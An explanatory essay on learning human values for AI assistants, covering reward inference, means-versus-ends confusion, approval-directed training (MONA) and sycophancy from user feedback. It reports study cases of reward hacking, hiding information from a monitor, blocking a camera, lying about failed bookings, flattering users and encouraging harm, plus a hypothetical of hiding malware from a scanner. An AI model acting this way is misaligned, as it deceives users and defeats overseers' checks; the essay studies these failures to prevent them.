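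Armstrong and Mindermann proved a result of this kind. They describe a person as a pair (p, R), where R is a reward function and p is a planner that turns reward functions into policies. The pair fits a policy π if p(R) = π, and with a suitable planner, any reward function fits any behaviour. The director's choice of the level room could mean that she wants easy access and plans sensibly. She might instead want nothing and have a planner that produces the same emails whatever the reward. Or she might want to keep the trustee out and always pick the worst way to do it. These explanations predict every email equally well, so watching her for longer doesn't help to tell them apart.

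An agent that knows only a user's behaviour can't put a useful limit on how badly it might serve her. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a theorem by Everitt and colleagues about regret, the reward an agent loses by not acting in the best way. For any policy, there is some reward function under which the agent's regret is at least half the largest regret possible.

Preferring simple explanations doesn't fix the inference. There is a shortest program that describes a planner and reward function fitting the director's behaviour. Running it gives her policy, and a few more instructions turn that policy into a trivial explanation, such as "she values doing whatever she does". So the trivial explanation is never much longer than the shortest one. Reversing the sign of the reward, and having the planner reverse it back, also takes only a few instructions. A sensible account of the director is therefore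 about as simple as one in which she wants the opposite.

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the sensible account is much more complicated than the trivial ones, because it would have to include the size of each of her biases. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods, apparently more for chocolate than for wine. Judgements about what counts as irrational also vary between cultures, and even within one person. They conclude that a learner needs "normative assumptions" that it can't get from observation. These are beliefs about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. People must already share some of them, since they often agree about what someone else wants.

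### Whether a short horizon helps

The proof covers choices with immediate consequences as well as distant ones, so a short horizon doesn't remove the problem, but it does make the necessary assumptions safer. Christiano thought goal inference worked in narrow domains, such as driving from one place to another, where people are close to rational and a simple model of their errors is roughly right. He doubted that it could work for designing a city or running a company. When the director books a room, she knows her options and sees the result within days, so her emails probably serve her purpose. It is much less clear that her last ten years of fund-raising served her deepest values. A short horizon also reduces the effect of biases about the distant future, but not the effect of mistakes such as forgetting about the ramp.

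A narrow learner also has fewer of her mistakes to identify. Arbital's definition limits it to helping with errors the person could recognise, so it can ask her about them. Formally, her answer is more behaviour to interpret, and people's accounts of their own values can change with the order of the questions. But the learner can fairly safely assume that she means what she says about a ramp.

Some of the trivial explanations would also do little damage. If the assistant infers that she values doing exactly what she does, maximising that reward makes it imitate her. If it infers that she wants the opposite, it will book the worst room available, and she will notice the mistake at the first meeting. Errors are more troublesome when they give good results at first but bad ones when an agent pursues them for a long time.

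### Rewarding the means as if they were the end

In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy study an error of this kind. In their opening example, Alice picks vegetables over ice cream. She may enjoy vegetables, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health. If an assistant wrongly assumes she enjoys them, it will cook more vegetables when it should be looking for healthier ice cream.

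They distinguish the reward of a state, r, which is what it is worth in itself, from its value, V, which also counts what it is likely to lead to. A learned reward r̂ conflates the two if, apart from rescaling and adding a constant,

r̂ = (1 − κ)r + κV

where κ is the degree of conflation, above 0 and at most 1.

Their main example has three states, which we can describe as stages in applying for a grant. On most days the charity is waiting for a funder to invite applications, which happens with probability ε each day. Having an application open is tedious and has a reward of −1. The agent can leave it open or submit it, and if it submits, the grant arrives the next day, with a reward of M. Then the waiting starts again. With ε = 0.01, M = 20 and κ = 0.1, the figures are:

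| State | True reward | Value relative to waiting | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Application open | −1 | 18.63 | 0.96 |
| Grant arrives | 20 | 19.81 | 19.98 |

An open application is almost as valuable as the grant, because the grant is one day away. The best policy is to submit every application. Each round then takes 102 days on average and earns a true reward of 19, or 0.19 a day. Under the learned reward, that policy earns 0.21 a day, while leaving one application open for ever earns 0.96 a day. An agent that maximises the long-run average of the learned reward will therefore never submit, and it will get a true reward of −1 a day, the lowest average any policy can get.

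With these numbers, the agent gets stuck once κ exceeds about 6%. If the grant is worth 1,000 and an invitation comes on one day in 100,000, a κ of 0.1% is enough. Marklund and colleagues proved that for any fixed degree of conflation, however slight, the agent gets stuck when M is large enough and ε small enough. Arbital's *Terminal versus instrumental goals / values / preferences* explains that an event's instrumental value depends on what follows it, so adding up instrumental values can count the same good more than once. The agent gets stuck because it double counts in this way, collecting the value of an open application every day even though the grant never arrives.

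### How the confusion arises

When developers learn a reward function from people's comparisons between short pieces of behaviour, they usually assume that people judge each piece only by the rewards within it. Marklund and colleagues suggest that people also consider the situation in which each piece ends. The director will almost certainly prefer a clip that ends with an open application to one that ends with an ordinary day of waiting, because a grant is on its way. The usual method would treat this preference as evidence that an open application is pleasant in itself.

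They proved that this confusion can be complete. If each comparison is between two single steps from the same state, the comparisons link all the states, and the data are unlimited, then the learned reward equals V plus a constant, so κ is 1. In the grant example, an agent trained on this learned reward gets stuck whenever M exceeds (1 + ε + ε²)/(1 − ε²), which is about 1.01 when ε is 0.01. With longer clips, the learned reward is a mixture of reward and value, and the agent still gets stuck.

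The confusion is severe when states with high reward are hard to revisit, like the grant, and some states with high value are easy to revisit but have rewards well below average, like the open application. Some real tasks resemble this. In a 2018 study by Ibarz and colleagues, an agent with a learned reward played the video game Montezuma's Revenge, where the player has to use a ladder on the way to a key. The learned reward was high near the top of the ladder, and the agent stayed there indefinitely. Marklund and colleagues also imagine an AI therapist for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder. Patients start by resisting a compulsion for a minute, then for longer. If each short success adds to the learned reward, and cured patients stop coming, the therapist earns the most reward by never moving on to longer exercises.

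The grant example assumes that the agent cares about its average reward over an unlimited future. If the agent discounts future rewards, the result depends on its horizon. Suppose the learned reward for an open application is 1 and the other two rewards remain 0 and 20. The agent submits the application if its discount factor is below about 0.96, which corresponds to a horizon of around 25 days, and otherwise leaves it open. An agent with a discount factor of zero behaves perfectly, opening each application for the reward of 1 and then submitting it for the 20. With the true rewards, the same agent would never start an application, because it would consider only the immediate negative reward. So some reward for the means is useful when an agent has a short horizon.

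How short the horizon has to be depends on how confused the learned reward is. If κ is 1, the agent leaves the application open once its discount factor exceeds about 0.06, so it can safely look little more than one step ahead. An inferred instrumental preference is a reasonable guide to the next action, but it becomes hazardous when an agent tries to maximize what that preference seems to reward.

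In 1999, Ng, Harada and Russell described what is now a standard way to reward progress without creating this trap. The designer gives a bonus for moving to a more promising state and takes it back if the agent returns. Leaving the application open then earns no bonus, because nothing has changed. But the designer has to know which part of a learned reward is progress and which is the true reward, and can't tell that from the comparisons. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem about slight conflation covers only the three-state example, and that their definition of conflation is probably too strict for real learned rewards. The developers of an AI therapist would also notice that patients never got better, though fixing that problem might leave the system pursuing some other means as an end.

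### The limits that come with a means

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Instrumental Goals Are a Different and Friendlier Kind of Thing Than Terminal Goals*, give a reason to think that instrumental goals are safer than this. They imagine someone whose only goal in life is to bake a chocolate cake. This person wouldn't mind if the oven melted after the cake was done. But if they still had to fetch cocoa powder, a melted oven or broken eggs would be a serious problem, because baking still requires both. Fetching cocoa therefore has the unstated limit that it must not make the other steps much harder.

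The limits are broader in a restaurant, where the chefs share the goal of keeping it in business. A chef baking one cake doesn't know what tomorrow's customers will order, so he should avoid wasting ingredients that any dish might need. The other chefs also need to find the eggs, so each chef should behave predictably and tell the others where things are. Most dishes need clean plates, counter space and money. Someone who cared only about one cake might seize all of these, but a chef working for the restaurant has a reason to leave them available. Wentworth and Lorell notice that this sounds a lot like corrigibility. They suggest building an agent that has no terminal goal and just avoids interfering with the subgoals that most agents have.

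The alignment researcher Max Harms, who posts as Raelifin, replied that the other chefs are working towards the same ends, and that predictability and openness follow from this. Harms agreed that an agent wouldn't want its own subprocesses to resist it, but thought the hard part was building an AI that remained like a limb even when it was much more powerful than the people directing it. Harms expected an agent with no terminal goal to turn the universe into batteries, computers and robots. The reply was that it would do so only where this didn't interfere with other agents' plans. Harms found the idea of shared limits useful, but expected strict limits to be either too easy to get round or so tight that they paralysed the agent, unless it had someone to ask. Another commenter pointed out that a restaurant sometimes has to close for renovation, which blocks every chef's immediate goals for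 the sake of the long-term one.

The grant example helps show when the argument applies. If the director knows what the application is for, she won't leave it open forever or bankrupt the food bank to perfect it. Those limits come from the application's purpose, so an assistant that has learned only a reward for open applications won't have them. To have them, it must learn what the application is for, which seems to require some knowledge of the director's deeper goals.

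### Whether an agent can learn the means without the end

Wei Dai raised this objection in a discussion with Rohin Shah about Christiano's essay. People want dollars because they can buy things with them, and would stop wanting them if the currency collapsed. Dai asked how a narrow learner would know this, since it might otherwise sell everything its user owned for dollars just as they became worthless. Shah answered that by default it wouldn't know, and that the user would have to give it more data, though the AI might be able to work out when it needed some.

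*Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) describes a similar weakness in inference methods, which have difficulty telling a person's true reward from one that also reflects how the environment works. The second kind may stop producing the right behaviour when the environment changes. For example, if the assistant has learned to value the library itself, it may keep booking the library after it starts to charge.

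Shah expected most changes in a person's priorities to be gradual, giving the assistant time to learn about them. In the meantime, it could keep the person's options open when it was unsure what they wanted. Dai doubted that a narrow learner could do this, because which options are worth keeping depends on what someone ultimately wants. Without knowing that, the learner would have to memorise the value of each option separately, like someone memorising a large multiplication table without having heard of multiplication.

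Dai argued more broadly that people understand each other's short-term wants because they have a fairly good idea of each other's deeper values. A new colleague who knows that the director would hate to exclude a trustee can guess that she won't accept a room with steps, even if nobody has mentioned steps. Dai asked why, if a machine needs the same knowledge, it shouldn't learn terminal goals directly.

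Shah agreed that the machine would have some idea of people's terminal values. It could at least predict that people don't want to die, and that they probably prefer happiness to suffering. But it wouldn't be able to turn this into a function to maximise, and it wouldn't need to. Dai compared the machine to a human assistant, who knows roughly what the boss values and uses that to interpret requests, without trying to maximise those values directly. Shah mostly accepted this description.

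An assistant can use deeper values in this way by applying Bayes' rule. Suppose it knows that the director has campaigned for disabled access, so it starts with a probability of 60% for the access goal and 20% for each of the others. Her first email to the library raises the probability of the access goal to 69%, compared with 42% when the three goals started out equally likely. If the assistant has misunderstood her values, the mistake affects only its guess about this booking, and later emails can correct that guess. An ambitious learner with the same misunderstanding would pursue the wrong values directly.

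This answers Dai's objection to the inference, but it makes the two kinds of learner more alike, since both now model what the director ultimately wants. Shah called these ideas speculative and knew of no mathematical theory of how to learn instrumental values. They also depend on the assistant continuing to learn from the director. *Corrigibility Transformation* points out that many partly learned goals give an AI a reason to avoid further changes to them. The assistant therefore has to treat its estimate of what she wants as provisional, which is part of the corrigibility Shah hoped narrow value learning would provide.

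## Training an agent on approval of each action

A narrow value learner has to infer the director's aims from what she does. Developers can avoid much of that inference by training an assistant on her opinion of each action it might take next. Christiano proposed such an agent in 2014, and researchers at Google DeepMind tested a version of it against ordinary reinforcement learning in 2025.

### Acting on a predicted rating

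Christiano's original essay, preserved on Arbital as *Approval directed agents*, describes an agent that comes up with possible actions, estimates how its overseer would rate each one if she thought about it at length, and takes the one with the highest expected rating. The overseer seldom has to rate anything herself, because the agent acts on its predictions. One overseer could therefore supervise many agents, and the predicted ratings could reflect hours of thought about an email she would only glance at for ten seconds.

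This lets the agent do things she would never have thought of. An assistant could search a council directory, find a free room above the fire station, predict that she would be delighted, and ask for it, whereas an assistant that imitated her would almost never ask for that room. She only has to recognise a good idea, which is usually easier than having one. In *David Lindner on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval* (Filan, 2025), Lindner, one of the DeepMind researchers, says he often reads a student's research proposal and thinks it is a great idea he would not have come up with himself.

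The agent takes an action only if it looks good to both the agent and the overseer, so the weaker judge limits how good its actions can be. In chess, it would play the moves the overseer believes are good, even if better ones exist. Christiano thought developers could raise this limit by applying ratings to smaller decisions, such as which lines of play a chess program explores next. If the agent makes billions of small choices, each as good as a person could make after long thought, the whole system could be much smarter than the person.

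Christiano also expected careless ratings to do limited harm. If the director were bored and rated everything superficially, the agent would do mediocre work, and she would soon notice. But a bored director would overrate more actions, and the agent could find them.

### What the overseer has to know

In *Abstract approval-direction*, another of his essays on Arbital, Christiano writes that judging an action requires much less knowledge than judging a whole future. The overseer needs to know everything the agent knows, "and nothing more".

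Suppose an agent must choose between two boxes, one of which contains a diamond, and its evidence suggests a 70% chance that the diamond is in box A. If the overseer weighs the same evidence for at least as long, she will also favour box A, which is the best choice the agent can make with what it knows. Letting her look inside the boxes wouldn't improve the agent's choice, because it would still have to predict her rating from its own evidence and would still choose A.

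The overseer's extra knowledge can do harm if she uses it badly. In Christiano's example, an agent thinks a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing and believes the overseer knows whether it will. If she always rates the best action 1 and everything else 0, driving across has an expected rating of 0.99 and a detour has 0.01, so the agent crosses. She can prevent this by rating the decision on the evidence the agent had, or by making the ratings reflect the stakes. If a collapse gets 0, a safe crossing 1 and a detour 0.995, the agent takes the detour, because driving across still has an expected rating of 0.99.

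An overseer will struggle to keep up as agents learn things that she doesn't know. Christiano proposes bootstrapping, in which an agent she already trusts helps her rate a slightly more capable one. The earlier agent might explain the newer one's evidence, suggest better ways to rate it, or do the rating itself. Iterated amplification relies on similar help from earlier models. The first overseer doesn't have to understand the last agent, but at each stage she must recognise and approve of real improvements.

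Christiano was unsure whether a week or so of working with AI assistants could inform a person well enough. Imagining a much longer period of reflection is risky too, because thinking for that long could change what someone cares about. The answer the director would give after a few hours at her desk is easier to predict and less likely to be strange.

### Rewards that stop at the present step

Myopic training gives an action credit only for its own reward, and none for the rewards that follow it. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, combine this with ratings that look further ahead. MONA stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, and it trains the agent towards the policy

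π(s) = argmax_a [r_I(s, a) + r_A(s, a)]

where r_I is the immediate reward for action a in state s, and r_A is the overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later. The agent can still carry out long plans. If the director sees that a thank-you letter may bring in a donation next year, she will approve of it now, and training will favour it. The foresight comes from her and not from rewards that arrive next year.

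Suppose the director asks the assistant to write a checklist for judging venues and then choose a venue. She rates the checklist from 0 to 1. The reward for choosing the venue is the share of checklist items that the venue meets. The assistant could write a thorough list, an easy one that any room would pass, or one that is padded with official-sounding items but leaves out step-free access.

| Checklist | Approval at step 1 | Reward at step 2 | Total |
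|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 0.8 | 0.7 | 1.5 |
| Easy | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| Padded | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 |

An agent trained on the total will write the easy list, because the perfect score at step 2 more than makes up for the lower approval at step 1. With a discount factor of γ, it prefers the easy list to the thorough one whenever γ is above two-thirds. Under myopic training, only the first column affects the choice of checklist, so the agent has no reason to set up an easy reward for later, and the easy list scores 0.2 lower than the thorough one. But the padded list now scores highest, because the agent is still rewarded for fooling the director at step 1.

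Farquhar and colleagues used causal diagrams to prove a general version of this. An agent trained with MONA has an incentive to influence the current state, its immediate reward and the approval it gets now, but not any later state or reward. They call a trick like the easy checklist multi-step reward hacking, because it works only if the agent takes at least two steps, none of which would help on its own. The padded checklist is a single-step hack. They expect single-step hacks to be easier to catch, since a single step gives the agent fewer ways to tamper with the evaluation or reach situations that nobody understands.

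Farquhar and colleagues also compared MONA with imitation. Suppose approval measures the result the director could expect if she took over after the agent's action, and this result is worth 50 if the agent emails the church hall and 80 if it emails the library. If she emails the hall 70% of the time and the library otherwise, she averages 59, and so does a perfect imitator. An agent trained with MONA picks the library and gets 80. They proved that if such estimates are accurate and training is perfect, the agent does at least as well as the overseer from every state. If the estimates instead describe what the best possible agent would achieve after each action, MONA finds the best policy.

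### Tests with code, loans and a camera

The DeepMind team compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings where they expected multi-step hacks. In the two that used a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, both agents received the same feedback at each step, but only ordinary reinforcement learning also counted the second step's reward towards the first.

One setting resembles the director's checklist. The agent reads a programming problem, writes ten tests for a solution, and then writes the solution. Another copy of Gemini scores the tests for validity and correctness, but isn't instructed to check whether they cover the whole problem. The second reward is the share of the agent's own tests that its code passes, minus 0.002 for each character of code. The researchers held back a separate set of good tests to measure whether the code worked.

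After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent was cheating heavily. Asked to sort a list of numbers, it wrote the same test ten times, using a list that was already in order, and a function that returned the list unchanged. This took eight fewer characters than sorting the list, which increased its reward by 0.016. MONA's agent sorted the list. Later, the ordinary agent gave every test the same answer and wrote code that always returned that answer. Over ten runs of each method, the ordinary agents earned more of the reward they were trained on but did worse on the held-back tests. Both kinds of agent tried cheating during training, but only the ordinary ones learned to rely on it.

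Filan questioned how much of this result came from myopic training. If easy and thorough tests score equally well for correctness, MONA doesn't reward either kind more, and easy ones are shorter. Lindner thought the model scoring the tests probably also gave thorough ones slightly higher scores, as a person would, but the team had not run a version that rewarded correctness alone. The team also initially instructed the agents to act as bad programmers, because Gemini was otherwise too good at the problems to improve. The experiment therefore shows that later rewards can teach an agent to cheat, but it gives only a rough idea of how often this would happen when developers train a normal coding assistant.

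In the second setting, the agent summarises a loan application and then accepts or rejects it based only on the summary. The researchers invented the data so that the applicant's nationality always predicted the right decision, while comparing income with expenses predicted it 70% of the time. A correct decision earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one −1, so an agent that ignores nationality can average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. A monitor penalises any mention of nationality in the summary, even an indirect one.

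MONA's agents scored about 0.4. The ordinary agents scored well above that without setting off the monitor, because they had learned to hide nationality in the tone of the summary. For example, when a Welsh teacher applied with an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113, the agent summarised her finances favourably. When the researchers changed only "Welsh" to "English", the agent warned that she had very little disposable income. Across the data, changing the nationality greatly reduced the ordinary agents' scores and had almost no effect on MONA's.

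The team once reversed the monitor's reward by mistake, which encouraged agents to mention nationality, but the ordinary agents still hid it. The researchers suspect that Gemini already tended to avoid mentioning nationality, so the agents learned a hidden method first. Developers therefore can't assume that an agent's written reasoning is honest just because nobody trained the agent to evade a monitor.

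The third setting is a small grid with two boxes and a hole. Each box the agent pushes into the hole adds 1 to its reward, and each move subtracts 0.01. A camera ends the task as soon as it detects a box going in, so the agent is supposed to deliver just one. But the agent can block the camera with a box and then deliver both. Even if this takes 20 extra moves, they subtract only 0.2, while the second box adds 1. Approval was calculated from how well each move served the intended plan.

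*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports the final figures for neural networks from DeepMind's released data. The ordinary agents blocked the camera and cheated 91.5% of the time, and did the intended task 7.7% of the time. The MONA agents cheated 0.0% of the time and did the intended task 99.9% of the time. Farquhar and colleagues also started MONA with an agent that always cheated, and it unlearned the trick. That result is stronger evidence than the coding test that myopic training changes which behavior is rewarded, because the training can't have worked merely by keeping the agent from discovering the trick.

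A fourth test, with two agents bidding in auctions, was inconclusive. The researchers expected ordinary training to teach the agents to take turns winning at very low prices. The agents tried this, and sometimes signalled their limits through their opening bids, but they always went back to bidding competitively, so there was no lasting collusion for MONA to prevent.

### When outcomes leak into approval

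MONA protects against later rewards only if they don't affect approval. If the director waited to see how well the venue met the checklist and added that score to her rating, the easy list would get 1.6 again. Farquhar and colleagues describe six ways to produce approval, roughly from safest to least safe:

| How the overseer arrives at a rating | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| She predicts whether the action would help her finish the task herself | She rejects good plans that she couldn't carry out |
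| She predicts how useful it will be if the agent carries on | She may misjudge it, but the agent gains only from benefits she can see |
| She asks a better forecaster, such as a prediction market | The forecast may include the reward from a trick without revealing the trick |
| She finishes the task in a simulator or in reality, and rates the result | The agent can nudge her into completing a trick for it |
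| The agent finishes the task in a simulator | Any trick that works in the simulator earns approval |
| The agent finishes the task in reality | This is ordinary reinforcement learning |

One experiment in the loan setting used something close to the fourth method. A frozen copy of the model read each summary and made a decision, and the reward for that decision served as the approval for the summary. The agent soon learned to write negative summaries for English applicants, which led the frozen copy to reject them. The cheating had come back even though training was still myopic.

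Outcomes can also influence the ratings gradually, as the director learns from experience. She may notice that meetings planned with easy checklists always produce excellent scores. If this raises her rating of easy checklists from 0.6 to above 0.8, myopic training will favour them over thorough ones. She can't just ignore past results, since her ratings are useful largely because she knows what has worked before. A builder can check for this influence by comparing her ratings with those of someone who hasn't seen the results. If she rates an action much more highly than that person does and can't explain why it should help, the outcomes have probably affected her rating.

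A rater who approves an action before seeing its results still has to predict them. Filan recounts an argument that Richard Ngo made against myopic training in 2020. In it, an AI writes the first paragraph of a book, and the rater approves because she predicts that the finished book will sell well. She doesn't realise that the book will be propaganda for AI, so her approval rewards the first step of a plan she would reject. Lindner agreed that such a policy could score well, but thought training was unlikely to produce it, because each small change towards it would also have to look better to the rater than an honest alternative.

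Filan's own version of the worry concerns a rater who can tell that an action will produce good figures but not how. A rater who didn't foresee the good figures wouldn't reward the preparations for a trick, and one who also foresaw the trick would object. For example, the assistant might propose hiring a fund-raising firm that is paid by results. The director can be fairly sure the firm will bring in money without knowing that it will do so by frightening pensioners. Lindner thought this situation was uncommon but accepted that a prediction market could produce it. Better forecasts can therefore make approval less safe, unless better explanations come with them.

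### Choosing the step and the rater

A step can be a word, an email or a day's work. Developers usually train chatbots on ratings of single responses, which Lindner regards as a kind of MONA already. For a research agent, he suggests rating its approach after perhaps an hour of work, instead of rating the result after a day. He would choose the longest step in which the agent couldn't cause a catastrophe or set up something irreversible. The director's assistant could draft several emails within one step, but the step should end before it pays a deposit. A step can also be too short, since the director can't tell from one word whether a letter will be any good.

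Builders can also add up the rewards from the next few steps and use approval for everything after that. In the camera setting, agents that looked further ahead coped better with inaccurate approval but cheated more often. When the researchers made the camera harder to block, agents could look further ahead without cheating. On a real task, nobody knows how many steps the shortest trick takes, so the builder has to guess a low number.

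Rating every step is slow. If a task has 50 steps and each takes two minutes to rate, the director spends 100 minutes on one attempt, and training needs thousands of attempts. Most builders would therefore train a model to predict her ratings. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, a survey, notes that accurate rewards for individual steps require expertise and careful annotation, and that each added reward gives the agent something else to exploit.

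*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) also reports that reward hacking has spread from models' final answers to the reasoning they write beforehand, so rating the reasoning doesn't eliminate reward hacking.

Scoring steps, which researchers call process supervision, is also not enough to make training myopic. Lindner says the term once often meant something like MONA. It now usually means training the agent on the sum of its rewards for each step, which in the director's case would again favour the easy checklist. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) lists methods that combine scores for steps with test results, or adjust the scores in hindsight. These methods can speed up learning, but they let later results influence the reward for earlier steps, which MONA is designed to prevent.

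### What the agent gives up

Agents trained with MONA will almost always earn less of the measured reward than ordinary agents, because they aren't trained to maximise its total. This is worth accepting when ordinary agents get the extra reward by cheating, as they did in the coding test, but not when they get it through a good plan that the overseer can't appreciate.

Farquhar and colleagues think an agent trained with MONA would be unlikely to learn a move like Move 37, which DeepMind's program AlphaGo played against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Top players thought the move was a blunder, but it turned out to be brilliant. Filan, who follows computer Go, was less sure, because Lee and the commentators took the move seriously once they saw it. Some of AlphaGo's new openings were harder to appreciate, but they often made sense to people who looked about ten moves ahead. Filan suggested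 training a Go program on the judgement of a good amateur to see how far it could surpass its rater. Because Go has a clear winner, this would directly measure how much playing strength is lost by training on approval.

In early 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised developers not to use MONA on the systems of the time, since people could still find and correct most reward hacks. They intended it for later agents whose reward hacks people might not notice. For example, an agent rewarded for profit might discover that it can make money by sending malicious software. If developers penalise it whenever a scanner catches the software, ordinary training may teach it to compress the files so that the scanner misses them. Under MONA, the agent gets no extra reward for compressing the files unless doing so looks useful to the overseer.

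The tests so far used approval that was unusually good or tasks that were unusually short. Heath replaced the exact approval in the camera setting with a learned model, which estimated how likely each move was to lead to the intended behaviour or to cheating. The best agent never cheated, but it completed the intended task only 11.9% of the time. The absence of cheating is not reassuring by itself, because an agent that rarely succeeds has few chances to cheat. The agent trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment. Longer training might make such an agent competent, or might teach it to exploit the learned model. Most of Heath's results also come from single runs.

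## When a user's immediate wants mislead

The director may give a reply a thumbs-up as soon as she reads it, then look at her calendar within the hour and wish she hadn't taken the advice. Developers who train an assistant on her approval must therefore choose between what she says or clicks now (her elicited preference) and what she would want after enough thought (her preference on reflection).

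### A chess program's first guess

A commenter under *List of resolved confusions about IDA* uses the chess program AlphaZero to distinguish three kinds of preference. In a given position, AlphaZero's neural network immediately suggests a move, which resembles an elicited preference. The program then searches through many possible continuations, and the move it picks, which may be different, resembles a short-term preference on reflection. Its long-term preference is to win the game.

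Suppose a chess program's network assigns a 60% probability to capturing a pawn and 5% to a quiet king move. The search finds that the capture loses the queen six moves later, so the program moves the king. The network's initial preference and the program's preference after the search are both about the next move, but the second takes later moves into account. Similarly, someone who wants sweets for lunch might want soup instead after thinking about how she will feel by the evening.

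With unlimited search, a game-playing program would rank each move by its true chance of leading to a win, so acting on its short-term preferences among moves would be the same as trying to win. The two would lead to different moves only when its estimates were wrong. For an assistant, too, the choice between serving a user's short-term and long-term preferences matters mainly because the assistant will make mistakes about them.

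The discussion under the list also gives one of Christiano's reasons for preferring reflection. He wanted agents to keep people informed and in control, but someone whose assistant has misled her doesn't know it, so if asked, she will say she is well informed.

Nobody can observe what a person would prefer on reflection. Developers can count thumbs-up clicks, but they have to predict what the director would think after an hour, and an assistant that predicts wrongly may confidently tell her that she doesn't really want what she asked for. Christiano also granted that a particular process of reflection could go wrong, for instance by making someone selfish and opposed to her current values.

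### Three replies to one request

On Friday the caretaker writes to confirm that the director has the church hall on Wednesday, but she needs it on Tuesday. She drafts an angry email accusing him of carelessness and asks the assistant whether the email is fair. Her sent mail shows that she asked for Wednesday by mistake.

The assistant would be most likely to earn a thumbs-up by telling her that she has every right to be annoyed and improving the wording of her complaint. If she had an hour and reread her sent mail, she would instead want the assistant to point out her mistake and offer a two-line apology asking whether Tuesday is still free.

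Her lasting interests might be better served by something different. She has known the caretaker for years, the charity will need the hall for years to come, and lately she has left every awkward message to the assistant. An assistant that considered this might suggest that she phone him and apologise herself, although she would find that unpleasant. She might agree on reflection, or she might say that today she only wants a room. The suggestion depends on a guess about her life that her request doesn't confirm, so the assistant has more reason to offer it than to insist on it.

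### Training on immediate reactions

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what a model learns if developers train it only to win users' immediate approval. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model with safety training. Other language models played the users and gave each conversation a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The researchers trained the assistant to produce more of what users liked and less of what they didn't, then repeated the process with the updated assistant. Conversations lasted one or two exchanges and covered bookings, personal problems, risky decisions and politics.

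In the booking conversations, the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to give a thumbs-down when they were told about it, so the assistant learned to say the booking had gone through. Sometimes it tried to talk them out of the trip instead. In the therapy conversations, it learned to encourage drug use, theft and violence in users who wanted encouragement. These behaviors appeared within a few rounds of training.

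The researchers then reduced the share of therapy users who would reward harmful encouragement to 2%. The assistant learned to recognise those users from their background details and gave harmful encouragement only to them. To see why, suppose, using invented figures, that susceptible users approve of encouragement 90% of the time and of sound advice 30% of the time, while everyone else approves of sound advice 80% of the time. Giving sound advice to everyone earns approval in 79.0% of conversations. Encouraging only the susceptible users raises this to 80.2%, which a developer watching the average would see as a slight improvement.

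Attempts to prevent this had mixed results. Adding conventional safety data, up to three-quarters of the total, did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in therapy conversations but improved the assistant's scores on standard tests. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped, but in the booking setting the assistant stopped lying and instead learned to talk users out of booking, which is harder to detect. When only 2% of therapy users were susceptible, tests for sycophancy (excessive agreement or flattery) and toxic language showed no difference between the trained assistant and the original model.

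Williams and colleagues designed their simulated users to reward bad behaviour, so the experiment doesn't show how common such users are. The background details also implied that susceptible users were gullible, although the result held when the researchers left this out. Later studies of real people found a milder problem that affects many more people.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users. The updated model flattered people, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI finished releasing the update on a Friday, changed the model's instructions late on Sunday and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

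OpenAI said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that developers had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, along with changes to the model's memory and the freshness of its data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believed that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Because several things changed at once, this account can't establish how much the clicks contributed.

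The reason the tests missed the problem is clearer. The usual evaluations looked good, and users in a small trial liked the new version. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy and went ahead because of the positive reactions. Those reactions were also elicited preferences, so the trial could miss much the same problems as the reward. OpenAI later promised to test for sycophancy and to let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when users reacted well.

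### Approval, dependence and regret

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, measured how far people's ratings of advice can diverge from its effects. They first gave 11 models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The forum's readers had judged every writer to be in the wrong, but the models said the writer wasn't at fault in 51% of cases on average.

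In one experiment, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. Some got a sycophantic chatbot and others one that was less ready to agree. On a seven-point scale, those with the sycophantic chatbot rated themselves about one point more in the right, and they were half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated its answers 9% higher, trusted it more and were more inclined to use it again. Personality, attitudes to AI and other traits made little difference to these effects. The sycophantic chatbot mentioned the other person less often, which may partly explain the effects.

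The director's angry email is such a case. If she rates the flattering reply highly and comes back, she creates more data that favours flattery, and the company sees a satisfied customer. But Cheng and colleagues asked people about their intentions straight after the conversation, so they didn't find out who later apologised or whether anyone regretted the advice.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined real conversations with an AI assistant for their potential to disempower users, for example by distorting their value judgements or actions. Users gave a thumbs-up to conversations with moderate or severe potential for this more often than to conversations in general. They gave lower ratings where there were signs that their judgements or actions had actually been distorted, and they often expressed regret in those conversations. This fits the idea that people approve of such help until they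 see its effects. But each rating covered a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a different reply. Neither this research nor Cheng and colleagues' experiments tested whether deployed assistants single out susceptible users.

### Rating a reply after its consequences

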